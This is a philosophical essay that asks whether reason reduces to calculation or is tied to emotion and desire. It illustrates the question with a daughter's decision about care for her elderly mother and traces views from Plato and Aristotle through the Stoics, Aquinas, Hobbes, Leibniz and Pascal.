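# Reason as calculation, and the case for reason as tied to emotion and desire

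## What does it mean to say that reason has been reduced to calculation?

Philosophers, economists and computer scientists study what it takes to think and act reasonably. One widespread account requires only that a person's beliefs and preferences be consistent with one another and that the person choose effective means to whatever goals they have. Critics complain that this account reduces reason to calculation, and they hold that reasoning well also involves wanting and feeling the right things. Their complaint conflates several claims that could be true or false independently, as an ordinary decision can show.

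### A decision about care

Ruth's mother is 84, lives alone and has fallen twice this winter. Ruth has found a decent care home ten minutes from her own flat, but her mother does not want to go. Ruth could instead pay carers to visit morning and evening, but her mother would be alone at night. The home will hold the room for a month. Ruth talks it over with a logician, a consultant who advises hospitals on efficiency, and an old friend whose judgement she trusts.

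The logician listens for conflicts. Ruth believes that her mother is safe only with someone in the building at night. She knows that visiting carers go home at eight. On tired evenings she also believes that her mother would be perfectly safe with visiting carers. At least one of those beliefs has to be false. Her preferences conflict too. She prefers the care home to visiting carers, visiting carers to having her mother in the spare room, and having her mother in the spare room to the care home, so whichever she picks, she likes another option better. The logician can point this out without having met the mother or knowing anything about falls. He is checking Ruth's *logical rationality*, which is whether she reasons validly and keeps her beliefs and preferences consistent, whatever they are about.

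Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, explain why such checks can ignore the circumstances. The fault typically lies in a combination of attitudes, whatever their content. Believing something and also believing its opposite, for example, is a fault whatever the belief is about. (Their term, structural rationality, is a little wider, since it also covers people who do not intend the steps they think necessary for their own goal.) But the check does not show which belief Ruth should drop. She would restore consistency just as well by deciding that her mother needs nobody at night. And not every inconsistency is clearly a failing. An author may believe each statement in her book and also believe, out of modesty, that the book contains a mistake somewhere. Those beliefs cannot all be true, yet she seems reasonable.

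The consultant wants to know what Ruth is trying to achieve and what would achieve it. His concern is *instrumental rationality*, choosing effective means to the ends one already has. In *Rationality, instrumental*, Way (2012) gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes, and irrational to take no steps at all. Consistency is not quite enough, because a plan can agree with one's beliefs and still fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives the example of a woman who wants a gin and tonic and intends to mix the tonic with what is in fact petrol. Her plan is consistent with her beliefs, but it will not get her a gin and tonic.

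Suppose Ruth tells the consultant that she wants two things, a year without a serious fall and her mother still living in her own house. He asks her to put numbers on them, and she gives 100 to the first and 15 to the second. They agree that the chance of avoiding a serious fall is 90 per cent in the care home and 70 per cent at home with visiting carers. The care home then scores 0.9 × 100 = 90 and staying put scores 0.7 × 100 + 15 = 85, so her mother should move. If Ruth had given the house 25, staying put would have scored 95, and the answer would have been to stay. The arithmetic is correct both times, but the answer depends on whether the house is worth more or less than 20. That can't be worked out from the calculation, because Ruth had to supply the figure before the consultant could start.

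The friend begins with the 15. She knows that Ruth's mother has lived in that house for fifty years and said last summer that she would rather fall in her own kitchen than be safe in somebody else's. She has noticed that Ruth came up with the figure the morning after a call from the hospital. She wonders whether Ruth is drawn to a care home near the flat partly because she feels guilty about visiting so seldom. She also thinks some of Ruth's fear is justified, since her mother lay on the floor until morning after the second fall. The friend is judging *substantive rationality*, which means responding correctly to what is worth wanting, feeling or doing, beyond being consistent and efficient. Practical wisdom was Aristotle's name for the ability to see and choose what is good to do in a particular case. The friend doesn't dismiss the other two advisers, and she may well use the consultant's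 figures for falls. She can also be wrong, and no procedure would let Ruth check her judgment the way she could check the sum.

All three advisers are judging Ruth's *practical reason*, her capacity to settle by reflection what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason*, such reasoning is practical both because it is about action and because it moves people to act, whereas theoretical reasoning ends in belief. Substantive rationality applies to both belief and action. For Kiesewetter and Worsnip, it means responding to one's reasons, so a person fails at it by believing in astrology against the evidence or by staking their life savings on a horse.

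Some philosophers would object to the friend's use of the word "rational". John Broome, whose argument Kiesewetter and Worsnip set out, holds that whether a person is rational depends only on what is in her mind, while what she has reason to do may depend on facts she does not know. If Lois does not know that her fish contains salmonella, she has a decisive reason not to eat it, but she is not irrational if she does. Defenders of substantive rationality answer that it requires only that people respond to the reasons their evidence makes available, and Lois meets that standard. It is debatable how far this dispute is about more than a label, since people on Broome's side do not deny that reasons can favour one action over another. Even if everyone agreed on the labels, it would remain an open question whether the friend could be right that 15 is too low, and whether Ruth could come to see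 this by thinking.

### What "reduction" can mean

By calculation, critics usually mean logical and instrumental rationality together. Given Ruth's beliefs, probabilities and weights, anyone can work out by rule what she should do, without asking whether the weights are any good. Reducing reason to calculation can mean either of two things.

The claim can mean that reason is nothing more than calculation. The 15 is then a fact about Ruth, like her blood group. Her friend might get her to change it, but could not show her by reasoning that it was a mistake. Applied to action, this view is *instrumentalism*, which holds that instrumental rationality is the only kind of rationality in action, so ends cannot be rational or irrational in themselves.

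The slogan that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality also has weaker readings, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the subject distinguishes. One is that all practical incoherence is instrumental. This looks false, because someone who believes she ought to visit her mother but does not intend to is incoherent, and she need not have chosen bad means to any end. Another is that every reason for acting is a reason to bring something about, which leaves open whether some results are worth bringing about and others are not. The reading closest to instrumentalism is that all deliberation is about means, so a person reflecting on her ultimate ends can do little more than find out what she wants most.

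An instrumentalist can still criticise some of what people pursue. If a man wants his health above everything but lights a cigarette out of habit, an instrumentalist can tell him he is working against his own strongest desire. A harder case in the same article is a madman who wants above all to set off a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. If he has his facts right and no competing desires, an instrumentalist may call him monstrous but has no ground for calling him irrational. People who find that intolerable think reason must play some part in judging ends, while instrumentalists doubt that anything could make an ultimate end correct.

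The other meaning of "reduction" is more modest. It is that calculation is the part of reasoning that people can state exactly. The consultant's sum is a small piece of decision theory, which spells out "with mathematical precision" the idea that rational action is consistent action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on practical reason. Nobody has an axiom for what a kitchen of fifty years is worth. An economist can use decision theory every working day and still think that choosing the weights is a matter for reason, perhaps the larger matter. The complaint about reduction does not apply to her, but it does apply to anyone who wrongly infers that the part we can make exact is the only part there is. Even the modest view carries a practical risk. Ruth may spend a whole evening getting the 70 per cent right, because she can look up figures for falls, and give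 no thought to the 15.

### Three claims about emotion and desire

The friend paid attention to what Ruth wanted and felt. *Desire* here means any state of wanting or being drawn to something, from hunger to a considered wish for a good life. An *emotion*, such as fear or anger, has an object and presents it as good or bad in a particular way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She takes the bear to be dangerous, her heart races, she feels awful, her jaw drops, she is ready to run, and her attention fixes on the animal. Theorists disagree about which of these makes her state fear, but on the dominant view, fear presents its object as dangerous. It therefore *fits* a dangerous object, such as the bear, but not a harmless one, such as a rabbit.

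Those who want to tie reason to emotion and desire may be making any of three claims.

*The causal claim* is that human beings need working emotions to reason well. Fear keeps Ruth thinking about the night on the floor when she would rather think about something else, and perhaps she would reason worse without it. But the causal claim could be true even if feeling is not part of reasoning. A surgeon needs her eyesight to reason well about where to cut, and nobody concludes that seeing is part of reasoning. Sight gives her something to reason about, and emotion might help in the same way. *Quick and Smart?* (2006) describes roughly this kind of view, on which emotions help finite creatures with poor information and limited attention decide fast, while an infinite mind without a body might manage well without them.

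*The assessment claim* is that emotions and desires can themselves be rational or irrational. Ruth is furious with her brother for missing a visit, then learns that his train never ran. If she stays furious with him for not coming, her anger no longer fits the situation, and he can fairly call it unreasonable. He can do so even if she didn't need the anger to reason well and it wasn't a step in any reasoning. People do not usually arrive at their emotions by deliberating, as the article on practical reason observes, but they justify and criticise them by giving reasons. Whether an emotion fits is also a separate question from whether it is useful or decent. Amusement fits a funny joke even if the joke is sexist and laughing at it would be wrong.

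*The constitutive claim* is that wanting or feeling is part of what reasoning is, so that nothing without it fully reasons. Suppose a thirsty man remembers that there is a tap in the kitchen and goes there. According to the constitutive claim, his thirst is as much a part of his reasoning as the thought about the tap. Without the thirst, he would have a piece of information about the house but would not be reasoning about what to do. This could be true even though nobody would call thirst rational or irrational and he needs no emotion to get to the tap, so the constitutive claim can be true in cases where the other two claims are not.

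There is one complication. The thirst example works because the claim says "wanting or feeling", and wanting was enough. Someone who held that *emotion* in particular is part of all reasoning would have to accept that people need emotion in order to reason, though they would need it as a triangle needs three sides and not as a surgeon needs her eyes. The constitutive claim also becomes bolder the further it reaches. It is easier to believe of a man looking for a drink than of a mathematician checking a proof. (Writers on emotion use the words "causal" and "constitutive" for another dispute as well, over whether evaluations cause emotions or are what emotions consist of. One can take either side in that dispute without deciding anything about reasoning.)

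The difference between the causal and the constitutive claim matters for machines. The causal claim is about what human beings need in order to reason, so it implies little about a system built differently. If the constitutive claim is true, no system without wants or feelings fully reasons, however good its answers are.

How much the constitutive claim demands depends on what desire is. Desires move people to act, give them urges, and incline them to joy or sorrow. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, distinguishes theories by which effects they treat as essential. One theory chooses leading to action, another chooses pleasure, and a third chooses opening people to learning from reward. The action-based theory is the most widely held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on desire. On that theory, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to get herself some, and her warm thoughts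 about tea are a side effect. The constitutive claim then requires rather little, since someone who felt nothing about tea or anything else could still meet the requirement. If pleasure is the essence of desire, the claim requires a creature that can enjoy things.

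## How did Plato and Aristotle connect reason with desire and feeling?

Plato and his pupil Aristotle, who taught in Athens in the fourth century BC, both thought that reason should govern a person's life and that it could not do so without desire.

### Plato's divided soul

In Book IV of the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930), Socrates argues that the soul has parts because some people are thirsty and yet refuse to drink. He holds that nothing can act in opposite ways towards the same thing at the same time with the same part of itself. When an archer pushes his bow away and pulls it towards him at once, one hand pushes and the other pulls. So if a man wants water and also holds back from it, one part of his soul wants it and another part holds back. Plato attributes the wanting to appetite, which he calls irrational, and the holding back to the calculating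 part, the *logistikon*, whose name comes from the Greek for reckoning.

Plato's account includes more than reason restraining desire. He adds a third part of the soul, spirit, with which people feel anger. Leontius, walking up to Athens from the port, noticed some corpses at the place of execution. He wanted to look, but the wish repelled him, so he covered his head. Then he gave in, ran up to the bodies and, angry with his own desire, told his eyes to take their fill. LibreTexts' *The Spirited Part of the Soul* attributes this anger to shame, since spirit is concerned above all with honour and Leontius would not want people to know that he enjoys such sights.

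Spirit is not reason either, because small children are full of rage long before they can reason. But in a decent person it responds to what he thinks is just. He will suffer hunger and cold without anger at the hands of someone he believes he has wronged, but if he believes he is the one wronged, he will endure them and fight on until he wins or dies, or until reason calls his spirit back as a shepherd calls a dog. Shorey notes that this is true only of nobler people, since baser people get angry even when they are in the wrong.

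In Book IX of the Republic, Plato gives each part of the soul its own desires and pleasures. Appetite wants food, drink, sex and the money that buys them, and spirit wants victory and a good name. The reasoning part wants to know the truth and enjoys learning it. A conflict between reason and appetite is therefore a conflict between two desires. When a student stays in with a geometry problem instead of going to a party, his appetite wants the party and his reasoning part wants the answer.

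Plato argues that when the wisdom-loving part of the soul leads, the other parts get the best pleasures they are capable of, but if one of them takes over, it fails to get even its own best pleasures. Socrates calculates that a king lives 729 (nine cubed) times as pleasantly as a tyrant, though Shorey advises readers not to take the figure too seriously.

Plato has a more serious argument for ranking the pleasures of learning highest. He argues that the philosopher has experienced the pleasures of profit and honour as well as learning, while the money-lover has never experienced those of learning, so the philosopher is the better judge of the three. If Plato is right, reason can rank ends, which instrumentalists deny. I doubt that the argument is enough. Enjoying some profit in childhood is not the same as living for it, and a money-lover could reply that years of philosophy have spoiled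 the philosopher's taste for profit.

### Aristotle on what moves an animal

Aristotle kept Plato's three kinds of motive but complained in *On the Soul* that if the soul had three parts, there would be desire in every one of them. He preferred a single general term, *orexis*, which is about as broad as "desire" in this report. It covers thirst, a standing concern for one's health, the hope that an athlete will win and the wish to be immortal. Aristotle left no treatise on desire, so Pearson, in *Aristotle on Desire*, had to piece the theory together from scattered remarks. The theory divides desire into appetite (*epithumia*), spirit (*thumos*) and wish (*boulêsis*).

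On the usual understanding of Aristotle, set out in *What Aristotelian Decisions Cannot Be* (Müller, 2016), appetite and spirit arise when someone perceives a thing as pleasant or painful. They are non-rational, meaning that a person can have them whether or not she thinks she should. For example, Ruth might wake up wanting to stay in bed although she has resolved to spend Sunday with her mother. Her appetite need not be irrational, since staying in bed on a Sunday often makes good sense. Wish, by contrast, comes from judging something to be good. Ruth wishes her mother to be safe because she thinks her mother's safety is good. In Aristotle's view, other animals do not have wishes because they cannot make such judgements.

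Some scholars put wish among the non-rational desires too, because Aristotle says in the *Politics* that children have wishes from birth but develop reason later. In a second paper, *Aristotle on Virtue of Character and the Authority of Reason*, Müller replies that infants may have wish in an immature form. Infants keep putting things in their mouths even when they taste nasty, which pleasure can't explain but an early desire to find things out could. The dispute matters because if wish is a rational desire, as it is usually understood to be, then thinking can produce at least one kind of desire.

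In *On the Soul*, Aristotle considers two possible causes of animal movement, desire and practical thought, which is thought that works out means to an end. He argues that thought never moves anyone by itself, since a person who acts on a calculation is also acting on a wish, while desire can move people even against their calculations. He concludes that desire is the one source of movement, and that it is prompted by its object, a real or apparent good that the animal could bring about. A creature with a sense of time can have conflicting desires, because an immediate pleasure looks good without qualification to someone who does not see what comes after it.

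Aristotle's *De Motu Animalium* describes a case much like that of the thirsty man who remembers the tap. A creature's appetite makes it want a drink, it recognizes through its senses or mind that something is drink, and it drinks at once. Aristotle presents this as an argument whose conclusion is the action. The want serves as a premise, which comes close to the constitutive claim, at least for reasoning about what to do.

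Aristotle, like the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, held that reason alone moves nobody. This makes him a forerunner of Hume only if desires come from somewhere other than reason. Suppose Ruth reads about falls among the elderly, judges that her mother needs company at night, and therefore comes to want it for her. Desire moved her to act, as Hume would say, but her own thinking produced that desire.

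### Deliberation and choice

In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that deliberation starts from an end someone wishes for and works backwards. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal. He takes health as settled and asks what would produce it, then what would produce that, until he reaches something he can do straight away. Ruth wishes her mother to be safe at night. That would take somebody in the building, such as a live-in carer. An agency could find one, and Ruth can ring the agency now. When she settles on ringing, she has made what Aristotle calls a choice (*prohairesis*, also translated as "decision").

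In Book VI, *The Intellectual Virtues*, Aristotle describes choice as "either desiderative insight or thoughtful desire". He does not say which phrase is better, but adds that a human being is a source of action of this kind. Choice concerns only what is still open, so nobody chooses to have sacked Troy.

He also holds that a good choice requires true reasoning and right desire, and that the desire must pursue the same thing the reasoning affirms. He bases this on a comparison in which pursuit and avoidance are to desire what affirmation and denial are to thinking. Theoretical thinking does well if it reaches truth, but practical thinking must reach truth "in agreement with right desire".

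A choice can go wrong if any one of these is missing. Suppose Ruth's brother wants the house sold quickly so that he can have his share, and works out correctly that the care home is the fastest way to empty it. His reasoning is sound, but he has made a bad choice because of what he wants. Ruth might want what she should for her mother but reason from a falsehood, and pick a home that, unknown to her, has nobody on duty at night. Or she might reason correctly that she ought to visit on Sunday, but stay in bed. The consultant who scored her options in the last section could have caught her mistake about the night staff, but he had no way to object to her brother's aim.

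Someone who drags herself out of bed and goes does better, but Aristotle still ranks her below a person who wants to go. In the fully virtuous person, the two sides of the soul "chime together", in Müller's translation. Scholars disagree about how reason brings this about. Many think it can only direct attention. For example, a smoker who dwells on the illness ahead finds that his craving weakens, because he already found illness unpleasant to think about. Müller calls this a kind of manipulation and thinks Aristotle meant something more direct. Aristotle compares a virtuous person's feelings to a child who accepts what his father tells him, and a father with real authority does not have to offer sweets. On Müller's account, people acquire this responsiveness by habit, as they become attached to their own sound decisions. If he is right, feelings can respond to reasons, whereas on the other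 view they respond only to the pleasures and pains that reason brings to mind.

In the usual account, which goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, choice results from wish and deliberation alone. Müller tests this against small pleasures, such as a cup of tea or a piece of music. Aristotle says that even virtuous people choose these for their own sake, but he denies that amusements are part of happiness, and harmless amusements by definition lead to nothing further. A wish for happiness therefore cannot explain why anyone chooses the tea, and Müller concludes that some choices must include appetite. One could reply that the tea is useful after all, because Aristotle also says that people need amusement to rest. But he says in the same place that they choose it for the pleasure as well, which is hard to explain on the usual account.

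### Who sets the ends?

So far the wish for an end has come before the reasoning, which leaves open where the right wish comes from. In Book VI Aristotle says that virtue makes the goal right, and that practical wisdom makes the things that lead to it right. By virtue he means virtue of character, such as courage or generosity, which people acquire by practice from childhood.

On one reading, upbringing trains Ruth to care about her mother's dignity as well as her safety, and reason then works out how to secure both. This reading fits what Aristotle says about the doctor, and Jessica Moss, a scholar of ancient philosophy, has defended a version of it. Gottlieb, in *Aristotle on Thought and Feeling*, calls this kind of reading Humean, though she points out that Hume's considered view is disputed.

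Gottlieb rejects the division. She agrees that virtue makes the goal right, but thinks practical wisdom does too. She relies on Aristotle's phrase about desiderative thought and thoughtful desire, which gives thought and desire equal weight. She also denies that people are trained first to feel and only later taught to think. A child who is learning to be generous is also learning to notice what other people need, so the thinking and the feeling develop together. On her view, nobody fully has a virtue of character without practical wisdom, or has practical wisdom without the virtues.

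I think Gottlieb is right that trained character and practical wisdom depend on each other, but I'm less sure that this settles the matter. Perhaps they still do different jobs, like a surgeon and an anaesthetist who can't operate without each other. But Aristotle says that virtue makes the goal right, and he doesn't say that nothing else does, so Gottlieb's reading is consistent with his sentence.

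Gottlieb's and Moss's readings differ on how far Aristotle is from Hume. If Gottlieb is right, the two disagree fundamentally, because Aristotle thinks reason helps to correct what people ultimately want, and that someone who reasons badly may want the wrong things as a result. If Moss is right, Aristotle agrees with Hume that reasoning does not supply ultimate ends. Even then he is not an ordinary instrumentalist, because he thinks an end can be mistaken. A person may desire a real good or only an apparent one, and a badly brought up man who lives for money desires an apparent one. Hume, by contrast, says in a passage that Gottlieb quotes that a passion represents nothing and so cannot conflict with truth. He claims that his anger no more refers to an object than his being over five feet tall does.

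On either reading, Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from what he calls cleverness, the ability to find the means to any goal. Ruth's brother has cleverness, which is nearly the same as instrumental rationality. Aristotle thinks it admirable if the goal is good and villainous if the goal is bad.

### Anger

Aristotle's view of anger is very different from Hume's. His *Rhetoric*, a handbook for public speakers, defines anger as a painful impulse to take conspicuous revenge for a conspicuous and unjustified slight against oneself or one's friends. On this definition, anger has an object. One is angry with a particular person, such as Cleon, and not with mankind, because of a slight that person has committed or intended. To slight people is to treat them as of no importance, whether through contempt, spite (blocking what they want merely so that they won't have it), or insolence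 (shaming them for fun). Anger also brings pleasure, because the angry person imagines taking revenge.

The Greek word translated as "conspicuous" can also mean "apparent", and scholars disagree about which Aristotle meant. If he meant "apparent", his definition explicitly requires only that an angry person seem to see a slight. The next chapter supports this view of anger under either translation. Aristotle writes there that people calm down when they learn that the other person acted involuntarily or intended the opposite of what he did. They also calm down when he admits the fault and is sorry, or when they come to think that they deserved it.

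Ruth's anger over her brother's missed visit should follow this pattern. Aristotle thinks we take a slight to our parents, among others, as a slight to ourselves, and that people are angrier with those close to them, who ought to treat them well. But her brother's train never ran, so he didn't miss the visit voluntarily and slighted no one. Once Ruth learns this, her anger should end without anyone needing to distract her or cheer her up.

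But Aristotle saw that anger doesn't always work like this. It also fades with time, at a feast, or when people have taken it out on someone else. The Athenians were angrier with a man called Ergophilus than with one called Callisthenes, yet they acquitted Ergophilus because they had condemned Callisthenes to death the day before, not because they had learned anything new about Ergophilus. The chapters also teach speakers how to make a crowd angry or calm, which a speaker can do by giving a false impression of the facts. So anger responds to how things appear, whether or not they are that way.

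According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Psychology*, Aristotle thought the natural scientist has to study states such as anger and pity because they so plainly involve the body. *On the Soul* mentions a definition of anger as a boiling of the blood around the heart, and this bodily change may take longer to subside than an opinion takes to change.

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle adds a standard for feelings. He says that virtue concerns feelings as well as actions, and that people receive praise or blame for both when they are voluntary. A good person has the right feelings at the right time, about the right things, towards the right people, for the right end and in the right way. What is right depends on who she is and her circumstances, much as the right diet for a trained athlete would be wrong for a beginner. As Gottlieb insists, that does not make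 it a matter of opinion, since there is still a right diet for the beginner.

If Ruth's brother had simply forgotten the visit, some anger would fit, because Aristotle counts forgetfulness as a kind of slight. Anger at the woman who answers the care agency's phone would be directed at the wrong person. An hour of shouting over one forgotten Sunday would be too much, and bringing it up again at Christmas would be too late. A person can also feel too little anger, and Aristotle thinks that someone who puts up with any insult to himself or his family is servile. Aristotle's standard is stricter than fit, as the last section defined it, because Ruth's anger might present her brother's conduct exactly as it was and still be stronger, or last longer, than it should.

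### The Stoics and Aquinas

The Stoics, whose school began in Athens about twenty years after Aristotle's death, thought that no amount of anger was right. Chrysippus, their most important theorist, held that an emotion is a judgement. To fear something is to judge that an evil is coming and that it is right to shrink from it. The Stoics also held that virtue is the only good and vice the only evil, so illness, poverty and insults do not really harm anyone. On this view, ordinary fear, grief and anger all contain a false belief, and people should get rid of these emotions by giving up the belief. A perfectly wise person would still have a few good feelings, such as joy and caution, because these rest on true judgements.

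Shorey notes that Stoics and Platonists continued to disagree about anger. Seneca, a Roman Stoic of the first century AD, argued against the Aristotelian view in *On Anger*. He reports Aristotle as saying that anger is useful as long as it serves as a soldier and not as a commander. Seneca answers that anger is no use as a soldier if it disobeys orders, and that if it obeys them it is no longer anger. He adds that a good man will defend his father from murderers out of duty, without needing rage.

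How far one agrees with the Stoics depends mostly on whether one accepts their theory of value. If it is bad for Ruth's mother when her son neglects her, then the belief in Ruth's anger is true and the Stoics' general argument fails. But anger as Aristotle defines it includes wanting someone to suffer, and a person who rejects everything else in Stoicism may still wonder whether that is ever worth wanting. The Stoics thought that emotions, unlike headaches, fall within reason. They held the assessment claim in a severe form, on which nearly all the emotions people actually have are irrational, and they denied that anyone needs such emotions to think or act well.

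Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who did most to bring Aristotle into Christian thought, believed that the Stoics and Aristotle's followers disagreed about the passions partly because they used the word differently. In the *Summa Theologiae* he distinguishes two kinds of desire by the kind of awareness each follows. Sensory appetite follows what a creature perceives, and its movements are the passions, such as fear and anger. The will follows what the intellect understands to be good, so Aquinas calls it rational appetite, a definition Thomas Hobbes rejected in the seventeenth century. Aquinas says the Stoics failed to separate sensory appetite from the will. They used "passion" for movements outside reason's control, and so thought all passions bad. Aristotle's followers used it for every movement of sensory appetite, and could call a passion good when reason governed it.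 Aquinas agrees with Aristotle's followers, and adds that a good act is better when the person's feelings go along with it.

Aquinas also adopts Aristotle's account of choice. Choice is an act of the will, but reason gives it its form by putting the options in order, and the will then accepts one of them. On this view, a being that could not want anything could not choose, however much it understood. But a being could choose without having a body that trembles or flushes. Aquinas believed that God and the angels love and rejoice by will alone, without any passion.

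## How was reason separated from desire between Hobbes and Hume?

For Aquinas, the will was a kind of desire that belonged to reason. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes separated the two in *Leviathan* (1651), redefining reason in one chapter and the will in the next. In 1739, David Hume argued that reason had never been able to move anyone to act. In the years between, Leibniz hoped to turn all reasoning into calculation, while Pascal, who had built a calculating machine, thought that reasoning depended on something calculation could not supply.

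### Hobbes on reasoning

In *Of Reason and Science*, the fifth chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes claims that to reason is to add and subtract, and that where there is nothing to add or subtract, reason "has nothing at all to do". Arithmeticians add and subtract numbers, and geometers lines and angles. Lawyers add laws to facts to find out whether somebody has done wrong. Logicians add two names to make an affirmation, two affirmations to make a syllogism, and many syllogisms to make a demonstration.

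Ruth's mother can supply an example:

- People who have fallen twice are likely to fall again.
- Ruth's mother has fallen twice.
- So Ruth's mother is likely to fall again.

Each line joins two names, if "likely to fall again" counts as a name for anyone who is likely to fall again. The first two lines share the name "people who have fallen twice", which doesn't appear in the third. A bookkeeper does much the same when Ann owes Ben ten pounds and Ben owes Carl ten pounds, and the bookkeeper leaves Ben out and records that Ann can pay Carl. Subtraction reverses the process. A logician who has the conclusion and the premise that Ruth's mother has fallen twice can work out the missing premise.

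Ruth's brother, who wants the house, would get the same answer as Ruth. The sum doesn't imply that a fall would be bad or that anyone should ring a care agency. Hobbes thinks people use "bad" for whatever they are averse to, so if Ruth added the premise that falls are bad, she would only be bringing in an aversion she already had.

For Plato, the reasoning part of the soul wants to know the truth. Hobbes agrees that people want to know why things happen, but he counts this desire as a passion. He calls it curiosity, "a lust of the mind", and thinks that it, like reason, distinguishes human beings from other animals. For Hobbes, then, Plato's student stays in with a geometry problem because curiosity is stronger than a competing passion, and reasoning is only what the student does as a result.

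Hobbes admits that people make mistakes in arithmetic, though arithmetic itself is infallible, and that an account is not correct just because many people have approved it. When two people disagree about a sum, they have to agree on an arbitrator, because there is no right reason in nature to appeal to. Otherwise they will come to blows or never settle the matter. Hobbes distrusts people who demand that "right reason" should decide, because they usually mean their own. He compares them to a card player who, after the trump suit has been turned up, insists on using as trumps whichever suit he holds most of. He thinks such people present whichever passion is strongest in them as reason.

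### Hobbes on the will

Hobbes's next chapter, *Of the Interior Beginnings of Voluntary Motions*, treats desire as a movement in the body too small to see. Movement towards its cause is appetite, and movement away from it is aversion. People call the objects of their appetites good and those of their aversions evil, and nothing is good or evil "simply and absolutely". A sovereign or an agreed judge can lay down a common rule, but the rule still comes from a person, not from the nature of the things.

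Aristotle thought that a badly brought up man who lives for money desires only an apparent good. Hobbes uses the same phrase for a chain of consequences in which, as far as a person can see, the good outweighs the evil. For Hobbes, the man who lives for money can misjudge where a chain of consequences leads, but he cannot be wrong to want what he finds at the end of it.

Suppose Ruth is wondering whether to ring the agency. She wants to when she remembers the night her mother spent on the floor, and is reluctant when she thinks of the cost. She hopes for a kind carer, then fears her mother will send the carer away. Hobbes calls this whole succession of desires and fears deliberation, and the last one before she acts the will. Other animals go through such successions too, so he concludes that they deliberate and have wills. Reasoning helps Ruth foresee consequences, each of which may stir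 a new desire or fear, and Hobbes says that whoever foresees the most deliberates best. But Ruth acts on whichever desire or fear comes last, whether or not she has reasoned well.

Hobbes contrasts this with the definition of the will as a rational appetite, which he found in "the schools", the universities where philosophers still followed medieval authorities such as Aquinas. If that definition were right, he argues, nobody could voluntarily act against reason, and people plainly do. His argument overlooks why Aquinas called the will rational. Aquinas meant that the will follows what the intellect takes to be good, and the intellect can be mistaken. A man who knowingly spends his rent money on drink may be following a bad judgement about what is worth having that evening.

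Hobbes's definition of will has difficulty with decisions made in advance. He holds that deliberation goes on until the thing is done or the person thinks it impossible. If Ruth decides on Monday to ring on Friday, by his account she is still deliberating on Thursday and has not yet willed anything, even if she hasn't thought about it since Monday. Hobbes accepts something close to this. When people say that a man once had a will to do something but didn't do it, Hobbes replies that the man had only an inclination. That leaves Hobbes without a word for having decided, which is what Aristotle meant by choice.

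Hobbes still treats opinions as part of the passions. Fear is aversion with the opinion that the object will do harm, and hope is appetite with the opinion that one will get what one wants. He calls a man's pleasure in his own ability "confidence" if it rests on what he has done before, and "vainglory" if it rests on flattery. So a critic can still fault a passion, as Hobbes describes it, by faulting the opinion in it.

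### Leibniz and Pascal on calculation

The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wanted to make Hobbes's comparison of reasoning with arithmetic literally true. He worked on the project all his life, according to Li's *Operatio per characteres* (2023). He planned to break every complex concept down into simple ones, give each simple concept a sign, and combine the signs. If the signs are numbers, with 2 for "animal" and 3 for "rational", then "human being", defined as a rational animal, is 2 × 3 = 6. Anyone who doubts that human beings are animals can check whether 6 is divisible by 2. With a complete set of signs, two philosophers who disagreed could sit down with their pens, say "Let us calculate!" and work out who was right.

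Leibniz had good reason to expect so much from signs. Couturat (2012), in *The Logic of Leibniz*, argues that Leibniz's search for better notation led him to the infinitesimal calculus, and that its success strengthened his faith in the larger plan. Leibniz hoped to reason in metaphysics and ethics more or less as people do in geometry. He thought Descartes's advice to think clearly and go from simple things to complex ones was correct but useless, like telling someone who has to cross a bridge in the dark to walk straight ahead. Leibniz's signs would serve as a parapet on each side, making a fallacy as easy to spot on the page as a mistake in grammar.

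Couturat connects Leibniz's project with Hobbes's idea that reasoning is calculation. But Hobbes thought that people in a dispute needed an arbitrator, whereas Leibniz thought that calculation could settle the dispute, though the two sides could also call in a friend. Leibniz also rejected Hobbes's view, as he understood it, that truths depend on definitions people are free to choose. For example, people can write the number ten in decimal or binary numerals, but no choice of numerals will make it prime.

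A person using such a system would not need to think about what the signs meant. Couturat asks whether the mind gives up too much for rigour by handing its work over to a blind mechanism. Leibniz argued that people already reason this way, and that no mathematician would get through a long proof if he had to recall the definition of every term at every line. Working without attending to meaning removes feeling from reasoning more thoroughly than Hobbes had, because someone who is not thinking about what "fall" means cannot be frightened by it.

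Even so, Leibniz was not an instrumentalist. He meant his method to cover ethics, so he did not think the choice of ends lay beyond reason. A person can believe that all reasoning is calculation and still expect calculation to show what is worth wanting. For Ruth's 15 points, he would have needed to analyse the value of living in one's own house into simple concepts that everyone accepted. He never finished his catalogue of simple concepts, and as Couturat points out, a deduction is only as secure as its premises and definitions.

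Blaise Pascal, the French mathematician, designed an adding machine in the 1640s. In the notes that his friends published after his death as the *Pensées*, he writes that the machine comes nearer to thought than anything animals do, but does nothing to suggest that it has a will, as animals have. Pascal therefore took an adding machine to be a poor model of a mind, first of all because it had no desires.

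Pascal also doubted that reasoning could be entirely mechanical, because proofs have to start somewhere. Reason can prove that no square number is double another, but not that space has three dimensions or that numbers never run out. Pascal says that people know such first principles by "the heart", as surely as they know anything they prove. He thinks it is as absurd to demand a proof of these principles as to demand a direct intuition of every theorem. On this view, a machine might carry out every step of a proof without knowing that the starting points were true.

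Pascal uses "the heart" broadly, to include love of God, love of oneself and the knowledge that one is not dreaming. But someone can simply see that numbers never run out, without feeling any emotion. So his argument shows that reasoning depends on something unproved, but not that it depends on emotion.

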